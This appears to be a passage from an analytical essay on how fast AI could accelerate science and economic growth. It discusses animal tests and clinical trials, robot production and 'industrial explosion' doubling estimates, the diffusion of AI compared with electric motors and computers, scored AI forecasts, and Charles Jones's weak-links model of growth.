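The London trial also shows how poorly animal tests can predict what happens in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that only 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drugs with enough data to classify, regulators had approved three as new drugs for the tested use. Many researchers want to replace such tests with human cells on chips or computer simulations. But counting the drugs that pass animal tests and then fail in people leaves out the dangerous compounds those tests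 stopped earlier. A replacement has to catch those too, and proving that it does will take time.

Speeding up the FDA's review would help less. Priority review takes six months instead of ten, and four months is a small part of a decade. AI might help regulators work faster, but turnover among the FDA's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

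Companies could close the gaps between trials without lowering any safety standard. They could recruit hospitals and manufacture doses for Phase III while Phase II is still running, as the vaccine makers did. This is usually a bad bet because only 40% of drugs succeed in Phase II, so the preparations are wasted three times out of five. If AI could raise that rate to 80%, the preparations would be wasted only once in five, and many more companies could afford to start them early.

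## Could AI build the laboratories, robots and factories it is short of?

AI could probably direct the construction of far more laboratories, robots and factories than exist today. If machines also did the physical work, they could make more machines. Calculations from US industrial data suggest that such an economy could double its output about once a year. But robots in 2026 cannot do most of the physical work, and even with capable robots the first doubling would take several years.

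### What extra capacity can shorten

Money can relieve a shortage of instruments, technicians or electricity. The extra capacity also saves time when researchers can run tests side by side. For example, the biologist needed one round of cell culture instead of ten once she had an incubator for every possible answer.

Building more laboratories, robots and factories would not make cells grow faster or shorten the follow-up in a clinical trial. Nor would it supply the patients that trials need.

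Building new capacity also takes time, but this wait postpones the first extra output without limiting how much there is later. Even if each power plant takes years to build, a country can build a hundred at once.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose robots and factories can make more robots and factories. The more of them there are, the faster they add to their number, so output keeps doubling. If the doubling time is T years and growth starts after a delay of D years, then

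output after t years = starting output × 2^((t − D)/T).

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Growth in ten years after a four-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 4× | 2.3× |
| One year | 1,024× | 64× |
| Three months | 1.1 trillion× | 17 million× |

If their number doubled every year, the million humanoid robots in Altman's plan would become a billion in a decade. At about a kilowatt each, they would use more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Their number could double every three months for only a few years. After a decade at that rate, the robots would need about 6,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

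### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought called this kind of growth an "industrial explosion" in 2025. They expected it to begin with AI directing human workers, continue with factories that robots run alone, and perhaps lead to nanotechnology.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since estimated its speed from government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder points out that Americans consume about four fifths of what their economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. If factories could also make robot workers, most output could go into further expansion.

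The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* combines the 2017 US tables with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. For every product,

output = amount used up in making other products + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment.

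If the whole economy grows at a rate g, every industry must add g times its existing equipment each year. The fastest the economy can grow is the highest g at which the equations for all 398 industries balance. At that rate, it doubles in 0.69 ÷ g years.

If plants ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, the growth rate g would be 0.79 a year, a doubling time of about 10.5 months. Poorer ores and construction delays lengthen the doubling time to 1.2 years. With those same allowances, it is 9 months if plants run every hour of the week. People would also want to consume some of the output, which in Binder's illustration raises these last two doubling times to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Several earlier estimates, including Davidson and Hadshar's, gave similar results, though all of them assume full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight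 months if managers redesign production around robots.

### The assumptions behind a one-year doubling

Binder assumes that machines can do every job in these industries cheaply. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. A $100,000 robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed would take nearly two years, even before the cost of repairs and supervision. Robots and computers would be a small part of all the equipment, so even if both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years at today's working hours.

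Jobs that robots can't do at all are a more serious problem. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Jones's model gives the same limit when bottlenecks are strictest. An economy that doubled every year would run short of labour in a little over four years, or sooner if the freed workers could not quickly learn the remaining task.

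Raw materials look less restrictive. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much costlier mining would slow growth only slightly. For copper, one of the scarcer metals, miners in an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. The ore would be close to the point where copper is locked inside ordinary rock and takes hundreds of times as much energy to extract, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil would run short much sooner, because building four times today's stock of equipment and structures would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years than one.

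The tables can also hide a shortage of one specialised product inside a larger industry. One commenter on Part 1 expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by expanding more. But he agreed that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. This is a weakness in the estimate, because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

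The annual rate also applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts for other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* calculates the fastest way to shift to the right mix without any fall in living standards. On that route, machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity takes much longer because power plants need so much equipment. With half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of six months, electricity first doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With only 30% reinvested and a delay of a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

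### How many robots there are

The stock of robots is growing far more slowly than these models require. Five million industrial robots were working in factories in 2025, up 9% from the year before, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, and the IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

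Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. The research firm IDC estimates that companies shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026)). Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026)), and the head of a Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000 (Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). IDC expects annual shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030, which implies doubling about every 13 months.

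Shipments are a poor measure of useful work, because many buyers want robots for research or publicity. AgiBot, the largest maker in IDC's count, has 300 robots entertaining visitors at a Chinese theme park and 100 guiding shoppers in ASDA stores, though one of its wheeled models inspects tablets in a factory.

Simple humanoid robots already sell for close to the price Binder assumes. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but Figure's full-size humanoid costs about $130,000. Parts alone typically cost $30,000 to $150,000 per robot, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, and suppliers have little reason to invest in cheaper mass production while orders are small. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that costs fall 20% with each doubling of output, as they did for solar panels. At that rate, ten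 doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000.

### What robots can do

Robots work best where the surroundings are predictable or small errors do no harm. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. Robots already inspect underwater pipes, and in warehouses they pick up objects as different as books and bags of sweets with over 99% reliability. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers, who accepted 99% of them. But no robot could assemble flat-pack furniture, cook a simple meal from scratch or clean a whole kitchen. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, though working long hours partly makes up for that. Their main difficulty was handling objects and places that were not in their training.

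Robots have improved since then. In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots completed 56% of household tasks, such as making a bed, in 30 homes they had never seen (Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Without training on a large dataset of human behaviour, they completed 9%. The gain came from data rather than better hardware, which suggests that robots' bodies can already do more than their software can control.

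Chinese factories are trying humanoids on one narrow job at a time. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot from the sewing technology company Aitu that separates pieces of one kind of fabric with 97% success. Aitu estimates that the robot could pay for itself in 18 months, but its general manager says humanoids can't yet run a whole production process without people. Small error rates add up over a long job. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time at each step of a 20-step job will finish the job only 54% of the time unless it can correct its mistakes. *RoboDojo* (2026), a test of robot software in simulation and on real machines, found that robots often completed part of a task but seldom finished it.

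Laboratories may be easier to automate than homes because their owners can arrange the room around the robots, as warehouse owners do. The robots would still need to be able to clear a jammed rack or clean up a spill, which the A-Lab's robots often could not do.

### How quickly factories can go up

If robots suddenly became good enough, manufacturers would still need time to make them. Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at how industries responded to earlier surges in demand in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with wartime money and urgency.

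The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if none go to other uses. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumps at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Ten million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. These estimates assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots, so production might grow faster with capable AI.

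Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Other facilities take longer. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. The Francis Crick Institute, a large biomedical laboratory in London, took about five years to build. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, a new reactor began commercial operation in 2023, ten years after its first concrete was poured. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to seven years.

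Concrete takes as long to set in China as elsewhere, so differences in construction time between countries show how much of the delay comes from permits, supply chains and experience. Better planning could remove some of that delay. But Binder's average delay of six months for structures corresponds to a construction time of about a year, because builders commit the materials gradually. An economy that needed many new chip factories and nuclear plants would grow more slowly than a six-month delay implies, unless AI greatly shortened construction.

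### The case that physical work stays expensive

In 2026 AI produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, while Figure's robots failed at almost half of their household tasks. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers need far more processing to see and handle objects, which people find easy, than to do logic and mathematics, which people find hard.

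Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, added this difference to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Restrepo's model, AI can do any job given enough computing, so as computing grows, machines take over all essential work and wages shrink towards zero as a share of income. For each task,

work done = human hours + computing used ÷ computing needed to replace one human hour.

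Bara makes the last quantity much larger for physical tasks than for mental ones, and infinite for some of them. The result depends on whether computing keeps growing:

- With finite computing, the world's total levels off. People keep doing an essential physical task if replacing all their hours would take more computing than exists, even though the cost per hour is finite.
- With unlimited computing, machines eventually take over every task with a finite cost. People keep an essential task only if its cost is infinite, and wages then settle at a constant share of income.

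In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. With computing growing 22% a year in the example, machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years.

The 92 years is an illustration and depends heavily on its inputs. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, instead of 22%, the wait would be 20 years. Bara is also inconsistent about the world's AI computing in 2025, giving it as 10²² operations per second in one place and 10²² per year in another. Using the per-second figure would cut the wait to about six years, even at 22% growth. But the example includes only enough work for about 500,000 full-time employees, and a realistic workforce would be larger, which would lengthen the wait.

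Bara assumes, but does not show, that some physical tasks have infinite cost. The human brain controls a skilled pair of hands with finite resources, so an infinite cost is hard to defend for any job a person can do. One estimate that Binder uses is that matching the whole brain would take around 10¹⁵ operations a second, though this could be off by a factor of a hundred or more either way. Bara's figures for dexterous physical work range from that number to a thousand times as much. Bara's model also leaves out software improvements that would lower the cost.

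Even if people always did the physical work, output in Bara's example would keep growing about 10% a year, because in the model, extra mental work partly makes up for scarce physical work. The paper is therefore mainly about who earns the income. Robot trials give a better reason to expect slow progress, but they show only what robots can do now.

### Early signs of rapid expansion

If the physical economy began to expand quickly, some figures would change years before total output did.

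| Quantity | Recent figure | Sign of rapid expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed each year | Up 11% in 2025 | Doubling every year or two |
| Precision reducers | Enough for 500,000 humanoids a year | Output up tenfold within three years |
| Household tasks finished in unfamiliar homes | 56% | Above 99% without remote help |
| Time for a robot to pay for itself | 18 months on one narrow task, by its maker's estimate | A few months on varied work |
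| Time to build a car factory | 8 months in Shanghai, two years or more in most of the West | Under a year in most countries |

Orders for machine tools and metals should rise first, since those industries must double within months in Binder's model. Their prices should rise too, as investors compete for a limited supply. The change would show up in electricity generation only later. For science, the most direct measures would be how long researchers wait for an instrument and what they pay per experiment. Both could improve well before robots can reliably do household chores such as making a bed.

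## How quickly do AI tools and AI-made discoveries spread?

Americans have taken up AI tools faster than they took up personal computers, but most use them lightly, and the effect on economic output is still small. Electricity and computers took decades to go from first working versions to ordinary use, mainly because organisations had to change before they gained much. AI may spread faster, since users need little new equipment and AI can itself help people adopt it, but there is little evidence yet on how much this shortens the delay.

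### Electric motors and office computers

Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until about 1919, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, often on several floors, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was working. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. The computer scientist Narayanan said in a conversation published by O'Reilly that these early attempts brought little advantage. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers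 could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and few owners would abandon a working factory to get one.

Productivity growth sped up only after factories had changed. Output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century, then about 5% a year in the 1920s. Cheaper power from the grid and the moving assembly line also contributed to the faster growth.

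Computers followed a similar course. Businesses began buying them in the 1950s, and IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then about 3% a year until 2004. Part of that acceleration came from productivity gains in making computers rather than from using them.

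Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied data from 1987 to 1994 on 527 large American firms. They found that computers contributed up to five times as much to productivity over five to seven years as over one year. They attributed the difference to slow changes such as reorganising work and training staff, which economists call complementary investments. These investments can lower measured productivity at first. A company that assigns a tenth of its staff to redesigning how it works has fewer people making things to sell, and statisticians count the lost sales but mostly miss the value of the better organisation.

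Office workers can start using AI in a web browser, so the long life of buildings should delay AI much less than it delayed electric motors. Their employers still have to decide who checks the output, which jobs to rearrange and who is responsible for mistakes.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expected AI to take decades too, even if its capabilities kept improving quickly, because "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change".

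*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own speed limits. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan used programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps. In the last stage, people adapt to what has become possible, which here might mean highly personalised software for everyone.

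Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that people change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, whereas institutions may hardly change at all. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. They also found that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation protects the slow parts from change. In law and science, competitors may use AI just to keep up with one another. If both sides in a lawsuit use it to file twice as many documents, each produces more, but the court settles no more disputes.

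One of those critics, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. He thought the essay paid too little attention to AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, but conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

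Others object to the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argued that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing almost any job and train a model on the recordings, and theahura knew of no reason why that should stop working. This is the best argument for a shorter delay. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could plan the reorganisation of the factory around itself, train the staff and draft the safety case for the regulator, although it could not make the regulator approve it. It could also fit into an existing organisation as a new employee does.

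*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Both views allow for slow early effects, so a few years of them cannot settle the argument.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his framework holds unless something like self-improving AI causes a break with the past. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They criticised people who point to a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, and end the discussion there, and they want researchers to work out how to make the trials faster. Investors who expect far more from AI also worry that institutions could hold it back. Marc Andreessen warned a Federal Reserve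 conference that month that regulation could limit AI's economic impact (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*).

### Access, frequent use and output

Access has spread very quickly. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, 54.6% of Americans surveyed used generative AI, according to Federal Reserve figures reposted by StockMarket.News (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a popular chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users showed only curious early adopters, and noted that ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users a year later. Growth then picked up again, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users across its products.

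Estimates of how many companies use AI vary more. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates* reports that about 18% of American firms used AI in 2025, including about 30% of those in finance. Yet 63% of finance workers said they used generative AI, so many may have used it without a company-wide system. A count of firms can also give small firms the same weight as large ones. TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026) describes a survey of executives in which 70% of firms used AI.

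Those executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same distinction with data from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Most use is still light, though it is growing. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025.

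"Use" of AI can mean very different things. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a survey in which most American doctors used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The guide also reports that nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as evidence of slow diffusion. But when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Some slow adoption that looks like human habit is therefore due to poor product design, which a company can fix in a single release.

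Changed output is the hardest of the three to measure. The US national accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*), so economists have to estimate its effect indirectly. Workers in the StockMarket.News figures said AI saved them about 1.6% of their work time, which might have raised productivity by 1.3% in total, or about 0.4 percentage points a year over three years. American productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so a gain of this size would be almost invisible. The true gain may be smaller, because workers don't always use the time they save to produce more.

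Recent studies by Federal Reserve economists are consistent with this. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has older causes. They also thought most of the transition was still to come. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported gains, mostly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs, but measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

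Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, takes a similar view. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) says he believes AI is beginning to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimated that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. These gains come from extra spending, so they would have appeared even if nobody had yet done anything useful with the data centres.

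Most people have also seen few new products from AI. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and compared it unfavourably with earlier revolutions that brought people tangible goods.

### How discoveries spread

AI-made discoveries must also reach users, and the delay depends on the kind of discovery. Better software can spread almost immediately. When OpenAI's model helped rewrite the company's serving software, OpenAI could deploy the changes without anyone else's permission. Biologists could also look up AlphaFold's predicted protein structures as soon as DeepMind released them.

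A new material takes much longer to spread. In 1980, John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported that lithium cobalt oxide, the compound that GPT-5.5 recently learned to grow as a thin film, was a promising battery electrode. Sony sold the first lithium-ion battery in 1991, after other researchers had developed a safe partner electrode and the company had learned to manufacture the cells. Electric cars, most of which use related materials, first exceeded a tenth of world car sales in 2022. An AI that proposed the compound in an afternoon would have saved part of the time before 1980, but none of the time after it unless it also helped develop the partner electrode, the manufacturing process and the cars.

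New medicines have to pass trials, and then doctors and insurers have to accept them. An often-quoted estimate is that medical research takes 17 years to change ordinary practice, although studies measure from different starting points. AI could shorten this delay when the problem is that doctors haven't heard of a result, because a model can read every new paper and mention the relevant one during a consultation.

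### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is an example of how AI spreads in a physical and heavily regulated setting. Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

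Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is the company's own analysis, but the difference is large, and the distance is long enough for injury crashes to be common. It is too short to show much about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance. By the statistical rule that drug makers use for rare side effects, even a record with no deaths would show only that the rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take more miles, which a larger fleet could drive sooner.

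Americans together drive that many miles in about 45 minutes. Seventeen years after Waymo's project began, most Americans still cannot take a driverless taxi where they live. In each new city, the company needs cars, depots and testing, as well as permission to operate.

Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

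Kapoor and colleagues use resistance to self-driving cars, despite their better safety record, as an example of people defending the status quo for its own sake. If the 82% figure is right, human drivers cause injury crashes more than five times as often, so restrictions that shift miles back to them would lead to more injuries. But the freeway ban is easier to defend than a general one, because Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about a year, and a low average crash rate is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations such as a police roadblock. When every car runs the same software, many of them can make the same mistake at the same time. Shared software also makes recovery faster than with human drivers, because one correction can reach the whole fleet.

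### Whether models can do whole jobs

Light use of AI may have a simpler explanation than slow institutions, which is that models can't yet do most jobs from start to finish. If so, companies are right to use them only for parts of the work. Test scores are a flawed measure of whether models can do whole jobs because, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, the tasks easiest to score tend to be least like professional work.

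The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is designed to avoid this problem. It tests agents on real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. People judge whether the client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

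That is a lot of progress for 13 months, but the best of these models still fails on more than half the projects. Salaried jobs are harder in some ways, because employees have to work with colleagues and know what the organisation needs. Fable 5.2 was also one of the six models that fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team sees a growing gap between work that a computer can check and work that it can't.

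The models' limited ability cannot be the whole explanation, because every company can buy the same models, yet companies use them very differently. In Ramp's data, the heaviest spenders spend hundreds of times as much on AI per employee as the median company. Some of this difference reflects the kind of work they do, since software companies have the most tasks that suit agents. But many ordinary firms also write software and documents, and nearly half of the businesses in the data paid for no AI.

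If ability is the main obstacle, productivity should rise soon after models can do whole jobs. If organisations are the main obstacle, good models will remain underused over the next few years, as electric motors did. The productivity data do not yet show which explanation is right, because they mostly reflect tools that companies adopted in 2025 or early 2026. The best agent at that time could complete one freelance project in forty, so even companies that reorganised perfectly could expect only small gains.

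### What forecasters got wrong

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that people had generally expected too little progress, which counts somewhat against the slow view. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

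| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 (most forecasters) | Not large | Not large |

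The least accurate forecast was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

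Forecasters were most wrong about what models can do, less wrong about how much people would use them, and roughly right about the economy. This pattern supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who said that even rapid gains in ability would take a long time to change economic output. The revenue figures count against a strong version of their argument, because customers adopted AI faster than careful forecasters expected. But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, and a company can spend heavily on tokens before its own output increases.

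The missed forecasts of AI progress in mathematics are weak evidence about how fast a trial can recruit patients or a factory can expand. They are a reason to raise any forecast of GDP or drug approvals for the 2030s that assumed slower progress in AI, but how much to raise it depends on bottlenecks that a mathematics test doesn't measure.

Scored forecasts about the physical world are much rarer, and several of them erred in the other direction. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged in 2023 that their estimates were about right overall, but robots still could not fold laundry as well as a shop assistant, which the researchers had expected by about 2022. They had expected AI to do original mathematics research in about 2060, decades after it could fold laundry, but the mathematics came first.

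Carmakers and taxi companies were also too optimistic. In 2016 Ford promised fully autonomous cars in commercial service by 2021, and Lyft's president expected them to provide most of the company's rides by then. Neither happened. Forecasts of factory robots, which involve less hype, were too high by a smaller amount. In 2018 the International Federation of Robotics predicted that factories would install about 630,000 robots in 2021, and they installed about 520,000. In 2022 it predicted about 690,000 for 2025, and they installed just over 600,000.

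AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most attention-grabbing predictions about AI. Five had been settled by August 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Attention-grabbing predictions are more likely than most to be wrong, so the ledger is not a representative sample, but here too the successful forecast was about a test and some of the failed ones were about jobs.

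Almost no forecasts about how many AI-designed drugs will reach patients can be scored yet. Such forecasts can take ten years or more to settle, and people began making them in earnest only a few years ago.

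## What do the limits imply for economic growth?

Cheap intelligence would raise output only modestly if machines took over only some tasks, but growth could speed up enormously if they took over nearly all of them. In one group of economists' main forecast, American incomes in 2060 are 13% to 19% higher than if growth had stayed at its usual 2% a year. A second group calculated that growth could become self-reinforcing once AI does about 13% of the work in every part of the economy. Their models are more similar than these results suggest, and the groups disagree mostly about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

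### The weak-links argument

American income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. The growth economist Charles I. Jones thinks those inventions may have been what kept growth from slowing down. (Benjamin F. Jones, whose model of research uses similar averaging, is a different economist.)

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The remaining human tasks limit productivity, and Jones argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

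Suppose machines produce an unlimited amount of whatever now accounts for a share s of the economy, and everything else stays the same. Then

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2%. The economy would gain this once, not every year.

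| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (one third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The results are very sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's published article, gives an output gain of 19% even if AI replaces all cognitive labour and that labour makes up half of all economic inputs. That figure corresponds to σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, output would double.

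These sums also leave out what displaced workers do next. If a third of the economy's inputs moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output of those tasks would rise by half. At σ = 0.3 the total gain would be 78% instead of 19%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the lower figure may be closer at first, but it is too low as a long-run limit.

### Why computers earn a smaller share of income

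Jones's main evidence that σ is below 1 is the share of income that businesses pay for the use of computers. When computers become much cheaper, businesses use more of them. If σ is above 1, the extra use outweighs the lower price and the share rises, but if σ is below 1, the share falls unless computers also take over new tasks.

The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing has become vastly more abundant.

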